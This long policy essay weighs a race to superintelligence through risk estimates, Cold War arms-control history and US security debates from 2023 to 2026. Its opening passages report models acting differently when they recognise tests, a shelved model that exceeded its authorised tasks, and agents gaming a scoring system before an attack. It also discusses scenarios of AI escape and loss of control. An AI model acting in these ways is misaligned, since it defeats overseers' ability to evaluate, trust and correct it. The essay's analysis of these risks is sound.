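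Models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's own account of Astra on this point. A model that behaves well in a test may do so only because it is being watched, so this weakens good results more than bad ones, which still show that the model can misbehave. A superintelligence could presumably recognise almost any test that people devised.

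OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports both sides. Testers found that the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks, and the company acted before release, as it should have. But the testing worked because the fault was visible, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear systems that would hide their faults.

### Evidence of progress

Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment from Claude Opus 5.5, the model it released in September 2026, as "low". This is some evidence against the view that every more capable model will be more dangerous. But the rating might be low because the model has acceptable goals, or because it isn't capable enough to do much harm with bad ones, and only the first would be reassuring about a superintelligence. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and the evidence for such a rating comes partly from the kind of tests that models can recognise as tests.

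Anthropic also uses its models for alignment research, and race advocates expect this to speed up safety work. If they are right, Tegmark's claim that capabilities will arrive first is weaker.

The approach suits problems with checkable answers. A computer can score a method for spotting deliberately planted faults in a small model, for instance, but nobody has a way to score whether a superintelligence will still obey people in ten years. The July attack began with agents trying to beat a scoring system, and automated researchers rewarded for high scores might likewise produce results that only look like progress.

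The events of 2026 should probably raise most people's estimates of how likely misalignment and escape are, but hardly change their estimates of whether people could recover. In the invented example, raising the chance of misalignment from 50% to 70% and the chance of escape from 40% to 50% would raise the overall risk from 10% to 17.5%. Sceptics who thought rule-breaking agents were science fiction have the most to revise, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who expected such agents all along, have little to revise.

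Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, is among the experts who have changed their minds. He now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI permanently, with disastrous results (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

### Whether a 10% risk is enough

A 10% risk is very high by the standards of other industries. Tegmark notes that regulators require the chance of a reactor meltdown to be below 0.0001% per year. A 10% risk over a decade is roughly 1% per year, or 10,000 times that limit. The comparison is imperfect, because a nuclear regulator does not have to worry that refusing a licence will let a hostile state build the reactor first.

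For a government whose rival is holding back, the answer depends on how bad loss of control would be compared with how good victory would be, both measured from mutual restraint. The less likely loss of control is, the worse it has to be before holding back makes sense:

| Chance of losing control | Where a similar figure appears | How many times as bad loss of control must be as winning is good |
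|---|---|---|
| 1% | Lower quartile of researchers, December 2024 | 99 |
| 10% | Median of the same survey | 9 |
| 18% | Mean of the same survey | About 4.5 |
| 50% | Irving | 1 |
| 70% | Williams | About 0.4 |

Some of these people were not estimating the risk of a race, so the matches are approximate. In the example with payoffs of 10, 6 and 0, loss of control is only 1.5 times as bad as winning is good, so the threshold is 40% and a 10% risk would not stop a government from cheating.

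But a ratio of 1.5 seems low for a government that puts survival first. Under mutual restraint, it keeps its territory, its constitution and its ordinary AI industry, and its rival does not build the AI it feared. Winning the race would add dominance and a great deal of wealth, but losing control would take away everything it has. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity". The risk in Russian roulette is one in six, or about 17%, which is close to the mean of the AI Impacts survey. Few leaders would risk their own state at those odds to dominate a country that had stopped threatening it, and one chance in ten is not much better.

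A 10% risk of losing control is therefore enough, on fairly ordinary assumptions, to put mutual restraint in each government's own interest. At 1%, restraint would be in a government's interest only if it thought loss of control was about a hundred times as bad as victory was good. Some philosophers would think so, because they count the future generations who would never live. A government that considers only its own security and its present citizens could reasonably disagree, especially if it expected superintelligence to cure diseases that kill those citizens.

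A 10% risk is a much weaker reason to hold back alone. Suppose loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, which puts the government exactly on the line in the table. If the rival races, the government already faces the rival's 10% risk. With the other payoffs unchanged, it does better to join the race unless joining would raise the danger above 20%. Katzke and Futerman's imaginary government built for a similar reason, to avoid a 20% risk from China. An adviser who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty would favour holding back alone and also trying to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by air strike.

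### Acting on a number nobody knows

Hanania concludes from the AI Impacts answers, whose quartiles are 1%, 10% and 25%, that there is no expert consensus for an outsider to defer to. That is correct, but a government still has to act, and averaging the experts' estimates doesn't give it a neutral way to do so. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but multiplying their odds together and taking the square root gives odds equivalent to about 9%. A government with a threshold of 10% would hold back if it used the ordinary average and race if it averaged the odds.

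The ordinary average is appropriate if the government thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. It then faces a 25.5% chance of disaster. Averaging the odds makes more sense if each expert has seen part of the evidence and exaggerated it. The ordinary average gives a few people with extreme views a lot of influence, as the gap between the survey's median of 10% and its mean of 18% shows.

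Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. This uncertainty rules out an estimate of 0.01% as firmly as one of 99%, but it doesn't imply that the true probability is halfway between them.

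Uncertainty about the risk of losing control is a stronger reason to wait if it is likely to shrink. Suppose a state with no rival thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and that the payoffs are 10 for success, 6 for never building and 0 for loss of control. Building at once has an expected payoff of 7.45, which is better than never building. If a few years of research would reveal the true risk, the state could wait and then build only if the risk was 1%. Waiting would then have an expected payoff of 7.95, minus any loss from the delay. The state could still choose to build after waiting, whereas a loss of control would be irreversible.

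A state with a rival gets this benefit only if both wait. If they learned that the risk was 1%, they would probably race again, though much more safely. So a temporary joint pause could appeal to governments that would reject a permanent ban. For the pause to work, researchers must be able to learn about the risk without building the dangerous system. Amodei thinks this has become more feasible since 2023.

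Planning for the worst case isn't enough to decide whether to race, because the rival's intentions are uncertain too. A government that can't rule out a 50% risk of losing control may also be unable to rule out a Chinese breakout. The worst outcome of racing is that it loses control, but if it holds back alone, its rival may lose control or use superintelligence against it. An agreement reduces both dangers, provided inspections would reveal a breakout early enough for the other side to respond.

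## Cold War arms races that left both sides less secure

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so people who argue about racing to it often look to the Cold War for evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares today's competition with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. Advocates of racing can draw on the same history, because the United States raced for four decades and outlasted the Soviet Union.

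### When defence looks like attack

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else. Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. Germany could not secure its overseas trade without making Britain feel less secure.

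This is the security dilemma, and Jervis argues that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Russia, for example, built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours used. This would have slowed an invading army's trains, but it would also have slowed a Russian invasion, so it threatened nobody.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
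|---|---|---|
| Weapons for attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous; Europe before 1914 came close | A dilemma, but states can often live with it; most of history |
| Weapons for attack and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Jervis counts nuclear deterrence as defence, even though nobody can stop a nuclear attack. A state that can retaliate is fairly safe, and both sides can have this ability at once. It costs little, and when both sides have it, neither needs to match every addition to the other's arsenal, and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Contrary to ordinary ideas about weapons, missiles aimed at a rival's cities are defensive if their owner would fire them only in retaliation, and a shield over one's own cities is offensive because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation.

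The security dilemma explains an arms race only if both states would be content to leave things as they are. It doesn't explain the 1930s, when Britain and France worried about provoking Germany but Hitler wanted conquest. Fear can also lead a government to overlook its best option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway near the Persian border. The memorandum recommended building the railway after considering what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, or if both did, but it didn't mention the possibility that neither would.

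### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and the American military detected the fallout. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* describes one possible response, a new weapon called the hydrogen bomb, which scientists nicknamed the "super". It uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and can be made almost arbitrarily powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission (1949), in a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, told President Truman that one such bomb would obliterate 100 square miles or more, whereas the Hiroshima bomb had destroyed about five.

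The commission had already consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The committee (1949) complained that the country was not producing enough material for atomic bombs, but all eight members at the October meeting opposed a crash programme to build the super. Six wanted the United States to renounce it outright because they thought it could become a weapon of genocide. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors, and that its atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if anyone broke the pledge.

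The programme's advocates considered this reckless. "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain," one of them wrote. Jervis reads the dispute as one about how much the United States would suffer if it held back and the Soviet Union did not. The opponents thought the American margin of safety was large enough for the country to survive being second.

Truman approved the work on 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes in which he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb too. Nobody had put Fermi and Rabi's idea to Moscow. In 1952 another official panel, which included Oppenheimer, suggested postponing the first test and seeking a joint ban on such tests. The United States carried out the test that November, and the explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

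The Soviet Union had been studying fusion weapons since the 1940s. It tested a bomb that relied partly on fusion in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so the American lead lasted three years. In 1949 the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb and could not yet have destroyed American cities. By the 1960s a war could have destroyed both countries, and neither could prevent it except by deterring the other.

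It is less clear that restraint would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen an American decision not to build one as a trick or stupidity. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the United States could have waited for the Soviet test of 1953 and still had its own hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union. If both men were right, American restraint alone would not have stopped the Soviet programme, but it would have put the United States at little disadvantage. This gives the argument against racing only limited support. The advisers could recommend waiting because the country already had atomic bombs to retaliate with. If superintelligence gave a decisive advantage, a state that waited might have nothing comparable.

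### Several warheads on one missile

Early long-range missiles could each strike only one target. In 1968 the United States tested missiles that carried several warheads and released them one by one towards different targets. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, were originally meant to overwhelm the defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. This seemed a defensive aim, since it preserved America's ability to retaliate.

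MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, made missiles in silos more vulnerable to a first strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while its victim still has 500 missiles. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep the other 800. Each side therefore has a reason to fire first and knows that the other does too.

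Critics saw this before deployment began. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a joint suspension of new strategic weapons, including MIRVs. The two governments discussed a ban that spring. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow was known to reject. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. The United States began deploying MIRVs that year, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

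The figures below count warheads that could strike separate targets.

| Missiles | Before MIRVs | After MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| American, on land | 1,054 (1970) | 2,154 (late 1970s) |
| American, on submarines | 656 (1970) | About 5,100 (late 1970s) |
| Soviet, on land | About 1,600 (1974) | About 6,400 (mid-1980s) |

The number of American missiles did not change in this period, and the number of Soviet missiles on land fell. But the Soviet missiles were bigger, so they could carry more warheads. The 308 largest carried ten each, enough to aim almost three at every American silo. By 1980 American politicians were warning of a "window of vulnerability" that MIRVs, an American invention, had helped create. Henry Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser when deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world of MIRVs a few years earlier.

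The United States could still retaliate because its missile submarines were safe. Jervis points out that missile submarines pose unusually little threat to one another, since a missile cannot find a submarine. Both sides could build as many as they liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. But both governments had also spent a great deal of money on MIRVs, which made land-based missiles vulnerable and gave each side a reason to fire them early in a crisis.

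### The treaty against missile defence

The two countries avoided a second race, in missile defences, in the same years. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such defences would only make each side build more missiles. Kosygin was unconvinced at first because he thought defensive weapons obviously saved lives. Many American scientists were making McNamara's argument in public, adding that decoys and extra warheads would always be cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them.

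In 1969 President Nixon proposed a missile defense system to protect American missile silos, and it survived in the Senate by a single vote. Three years later he and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two small defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a protocol in 1974 cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The American site in North Dakota had barely opened in 1975 when Congress voted to close it.

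Each government acted out of self-interest. It gave up a defence that probably would not have worked, and in return it no longer had to plan for the other's. Neither could gain much by cheating quickly, because a national defence needed enormous radars that took years to build and that satellites could see. In 1983, American satellites found that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty. The United States had years to object before it could be useful, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

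Of the Cold War cases, the ABM Treaty is the closest to what opponents of an AI race want, because both states gave up a whole type of weapon that neither had yet built on a large scale. Jervis notes that such treaties have been rare. The treaty removed the original justification for MIRVs but did not stop them. It ended when one party, the United States, withdrew in 2002. Vladimir Putin cited that decision in 2018 when he presented new weapons designed to evade American defences.

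### The Baruch Plan and the biological weapons treaty

The United States made its most ambitious arms control offer while it was the only country with atomic bombs. In March 1946 a group of officials and scientists published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous kind of nuclear plant. Inspectors would not have to guess whether a country's plant was making fuel or bombs, because any dangerous plant run by a country would be illegal.

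The American planners of international atomic control worried most about the transition. The United States would disclose its atomic knowledge in stages and keep its bombs until the system was working. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, told delegates they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*). Baruch had added a demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators.

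The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before discussing control. Each side wanted the other to take the risk first. The American plan would have required Moscow to admit inspectors and give up its bomb programme while Washington kept its monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, Washington would have given up that monopoly before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Stalin was already running a crash programme and may not have wanted a deal on any terms. In November 1949, two months after Washington announced the Soviet test, scientists writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) still thought the 1946 proposals workable but criticised American diplomats for offering them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

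The Biological Weapons Convention failed after the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, largely because his advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. The convention banned their development and production but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union used it as cover while it created Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise, and built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

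The Soviet biological weapons program is the example that best supports Aschenbrenner's distrust of treaties. The Soviet Union broke the ban on these weapons for about two decades, and small laboratories were much easier to hide than radars. Yet the cheating did the United States little harm, because its nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack. Jervis says cooperation is easiest when a state would lose little by being cheated but a great deal if the agreement collapsed. The biological treaty met the first condition, which is partly why Washington could accept it without inspections. An agreement on superintelligence would not meet that condition if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it.

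### How often arms races end in war

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so their rivalry alone can't show how dangerous arms races are. Political scientists have therefore counted how often arms races led to war across many disputes. Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that 23 of the 28 serious disputes between great powers that followed an arms race had ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 others. Much of this difference came from counting each pair of enemies in the two world wars as a separate case. Paul Diehl recoded the data in 1983 and found that only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that about three quarters of the wars began without one.

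Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison ran a better test in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005). They studied pairs of rival states between 1816 and 1993, which let them examine whether arms races produced disputes in the first place, as well as whether they made disputes worse. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have military confrontations and to go to war than rivals that were not racing.

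The study is evidence against the idea that building more weapons than a rival reliably keeps the peace, but it doesn't prove that the arming caused the wars. States arm when they expect to fight, as Britain did in the late 1930s, so some of those wars would have happened anyway. The study covers conventional arms, and nuclear weapons change the decision to go to war by making war so destructive.

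### The case that competition paid

In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Green argues that American leaders never believed the nuclear balance was as stable as theorists such as Jervis said. They thought that more accurate weapons, better sensors and submarine tracking could still give one side an edge, and that the United States was better at all of these. On this view, the arms control of the 1970s helped shift the competition from large numbers of missiles, which suited Moscow, to quality, which suited Washington. Matthew Kroenig finds in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) that the state with more nuclear weapons has usually done better in crises, because it has less to lose if a crisis escalates.

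Green is right that the competition continued past the point where, according to the theory, it should have stopped. The world's nuclear stockpiles peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, far more than anyone needed for retaliation. His account also suggests that the ABM Treaty was less an act of wisdom than a bargain in a continuing contest, but the argument for restraint requires only a bargain that served both sides' interests.

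The evidence that racing benefited either side is weaker. MIRVs gave the United States a qualitative advantage, but the Soviet Union copied them within about five years and put more of them on its larger missiles. A huge military budget did hurt the Soviet economy, but most of that budget went to conventional forces, and many other factors contributed to the country's collapse. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 coercive threats and found that nuclear weapons did not make a state's threats more successful. Jervis adds that superiority helps in a crisis only if the weaker side believes it matters.

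The gains also look large partly because nuclear war never came. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The policy can't be judged only by its outcome, because it might have ended in nuclear war on a few occasions.

Even if Green is entirely right, his history supports competing in AI more than it supports racing to superintelligence. The American advantage he describes came from decades of improving weapons that stayed under control, and neither side had to reach a particular capability first.

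### How far the comparison goes

As Hunter Ash observed, a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them. Governments can store thousands of warheads for decades, count them and dismantle them, and even a large arsenal does not threaten to take over the state that owns it. An AI system that nobody controlled might resist being dismantled or try to take over, which makes the case for restraint stronger than it was with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI because they can harm their makers by accident, as at Sverdlovsk, and some can spread from person to person.

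The nuclear race also had a natural stopping point, at least in principle. Once both sides could retaliate, a government that added another thousand warheads gained almost nothing, so the two could eventually agree to cut their arsenals. A race to superintelligence might have no such point. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, as Aschenbrenner expects, the race would fall into Jervis's most dangerous category, because attack would have the advantage and a data centre working on new medicines looks much like one working on weapons. If Fearon is right that submarines and decoys would survive, defence would keep its advantage and the two governments could safely wait.

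Some writers doubt that nuclear weapons gave a stable stopping point. Rendall (2022) argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nobody changes course. With a constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year, for example, the chance over 70 years is just over 50%. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, says that the world has been lucky with nuclear weapons and can't expect the same luck with AI that nobody controls. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.

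*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, 2026) examines why governments did not stop earlier. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people to treat something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. Rendall builds on Nathan Sears's research into why great powers so often fail to do this. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Sears's work to argue that *Situational Awareness* frames AI in the way that has proved most dangerous in the past, by putting national security ahead of everyone's survival.

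In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of his article, Rendall says that people disagreed about the danger of the atomic bomb when it was new. Leading scientists wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people saw the danger, governments had built their defences and alliances around the bomb, and getting rid of it had become difficult. Nuclear weapons also seemed to make major wars rarer, but a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. Each generation of leaders enjoyed that benefit and left most of the risk to its successors.

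The first part of this explanation fits AI well, because experts disagree about the danger while companies and armies are coming to depend on the technology. The second part fits less well, because many people expect the danger from superintelligence to come once, when somebody first builds it, and to pass if the system turns out well. Rendall replies that controlling AI may be a long and messy process, and that a solution may not last. He cites an image from Yudkowsky and Soares in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes, and nobody knows which rung that is. A government deciding one rung at a time could always find a reason to take the next.

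Superintelligence also differs from the bomb in that it is still hypothetical and hard to define. Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement about AGI and says its definitions are "all over the map". The hydrogen bomb was hypothetical too in 1949, when Oppenheimer's committee advised on it and estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. But physicists already knew that fusion powers the stars, and they could describe fairly precisely the weapon they were proposing not to build. Two governments that wanted to forgo superintelligence would first have to agree on what counts as superintelligence.

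Nuclear arms control owed a great deal to demonstrations of the danger. The world had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up a hotline and agreeing to a partial ban on nuclear tests the following year. The equivalent for AI would be the kind of warning shot that Tan expects to do little to slow a race.

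## What the American national security community has said, 2023 to 2026

American officials often talk about an AI race with China, but few mean a race to AGI. Most want a general lead in AI, with better models, more foreign customers and a military that uses AI well. Some officials and think-tank writers want the United States to reach AGI first. Others want to deter rivals from trying to build it, doubt that it would much change relations between nuclear powers, or want to agree on limits with Beijing. Very few serving officials have argued that racing to AGI would make the country less safe.

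### From Kissinger to the Manhattan Project proposal

Kissinger, who in 1974 wished he had thought harder about MIRVs, worried about AI for much of his old age. In October 2023, weeks before he died, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs*. They wanted President Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers of AI privately, and they hoped for an international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

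They did not expect either country to give up powerful AI. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. The ABM Treaty, which Kissinger helped negotiate, is close to a counterexample, since each side feared the other's missile defences and still agreed to do almost entirely without its own.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, started a classified exercise in 2022 in which officials from several departments played out an AI race with China, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that after ChatGPT came out that November, Washington policy circles took up the idea that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance.

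Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI was more restrained. He told agencies to keep the United States ahead in AI, adopt it faster for defence and intelligence, and help write international rules, but he did not make AGI a goal. He also told the government's AI Safety Institute to test new models, with the companies' consent, for dangers including acting maliciously on their own and automating the development of other dangerous models.

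Sullivan told TIME in February 2025 that the darker view of AI might well be correct. He saw no contradiction between safety and trying hard to win, because to him winning meant having AI that works for people rather than against them. So he accepts that a loss of control is a real possibility, but not that racing makes it more likely. According to the race models, he could be right about a leader that is far ahead but would probably be wrong about one with a hostile rival just behind. A few weeks before he spoke, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that the American lead was smaller than Washington had assumed.

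In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further by proposing a "Manhattan Project-like program". It wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project's supplies its highest priority rating. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of the military software company Palantir and is now an under secretary of state.

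Some critics of a Manhattan Project for AI, such as Tegmark, Katzke and Futerman, came from outside the security establishment. Others had much stronger credentials as hawks. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in 2021 that China's progress should worry all Americans. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, he, Hendrycks and Wang argued that such a project would provoke rivals to sabotage it, and they proposed deterrence instead.

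Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND took a broader view in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (February 2025). They thought that AGI was plausible enough for the government to prepare for, and they listed five problems it might bring:

- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage
- a gradual shift in the sources of national power
- amateurs who could build weapons of mass destruction
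- artificial agents that act on their own
- instability on the way to AGI

They warned that a policy designed for one of these problems could make another worse. The commission's project, for example, would add to the instability because it is a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first.

Mitre also co-edited the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The editors write in their introduction that the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe think inspections would expose too many secrets, as in the earlier example of targeting software, because military and civilian AI are often the same thing. They would prefer a "cartel" of leading states and companies that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This would help armies recognise each other's weapons, but it would not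 stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

### A race without AGI

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, opens by saying that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI, according to Transformer.

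The plan is mainly about cutting regulation, building data centres and power supplies, and getting other countries to use American AI. TIME found that it never mentions a race to AGI, and it does not mention the risk of losing control of superhuman AI either. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Dean Ball, who helped write the plan and left the White House that August, said most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was overblown and unlikely.

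The administration didn't expect AGI soon, so it was not racing in the sense that Tegmark or Katzke and Futerman attack. All three would let America compete for customers and for better military software. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were trying to build AGI, and the plan removed obstacles from their path, so the administration could help bring about a race to AGI without believing in one. Ball was also speaking a year before Amodei reported that AI was drastically speeding up its own development.

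The plan acknowledged that "frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and told agencies to support research on interpreting and controlling them. Opponents of a race also want this research, though the plan's stated concern was reliable use in defence.

The administration kept this position in 2026. In January, according to Ferguson, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to create an "AI-first warfighting force". In March the White House asked Congress not to set up a new body to regulate AI. In May Trump put off signing an order on government reviews of new models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

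The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had called for a Manhattan Project, moved on to other technologies and the AI supply chain. Its 2025 report set a national goal for quantum computing. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every part of AI production "from wafer to weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counts 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as priorities. UDN's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026) lists recommendations on sensitive data, chip production and Taiwan's resilience. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the commissioners also found that China's army is seeking Nvidia's best chips and that export controls are the main reason for the large gap in computing power.

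Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), with the House committee on China, published an investigation of Chinese AI models that anyone can download and adapt. The committees found that American businesses already use these models widely because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compare the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after a warning in 2012 and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. They recommend, among other steps, building a competitive American alternative. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a real danger, but it would exist even if AGI were impossible, and forgoing AGI would not reduce it.

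### Ferguson's case for arms control

Ferguson published his Hoover Institution paper on the day Trump signed the June order. He argues for détente mainly because of the danger of war. He thinks the United States is likely to reach AGI before China, which gives Beijing a rational fear of an American attack and a motive to act before it is too late, most obviously by taking control of Taiwan's chip trade. Anthropic had just developed Mythos, a model that could break into most computer systems, and had published a paper urging Washington to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson compares this moment to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, but sees much less self-restraint in Washington now than Truman showed.

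He also argues that the United States can't afford the contest. Since 2024 the country has spent more on interest than on defence, and the war with Iran used up munitions that will take many months to replace. He concludes that an uncontrolled arms race, "certainly" one with China, is against American interests.

Ferguson proposes that Washington and Beijing use their joint dominance of AI to stop models as dangerous as Mythos from spreading to others, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. He also wants a binding agreement between the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He ends by warning that AI could destroy humanity, but neither measure would prevent either government from building a superintelligence in secret.

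He expects China to negotiate because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, whereas the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. The Baruch Plan is a reason to doubt this, because Moscow was behind in 1946 and refused an agreement that would have kept it behind.

### Autumn 2026

The accidents of the summer and Amodei's call for a slower pace did not change Trump's mind. He argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that he described as "morally binding", though no court can enforce it. He said the same day that he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

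On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force, which also includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do.

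Clayton had rejected a pause a few days earlier, telling CNBC that it would be unwise for the United States to back away while other countries developed the technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He thought the government could promote AI and safety together, as it had with aviation. Like LeCun's comparison with jet engines, the aviation comparison holds only if people survive the early accidents and learn from them.

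Members of Congress took a wider range of positions. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders also demanded action. Some Republicans distrust AI too, but mostly for other reasons. Ferguson quotes Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that AI is "working against the working man".

Ansari was responding to an essay that Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, published on 22 November. When Trump took office in January 2025, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". In the essay, Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than themselves, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports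 that he also urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. Wang has moved a long way towards premise 1, but he appealed to the industry to change course and did not ask the two governments to stop.

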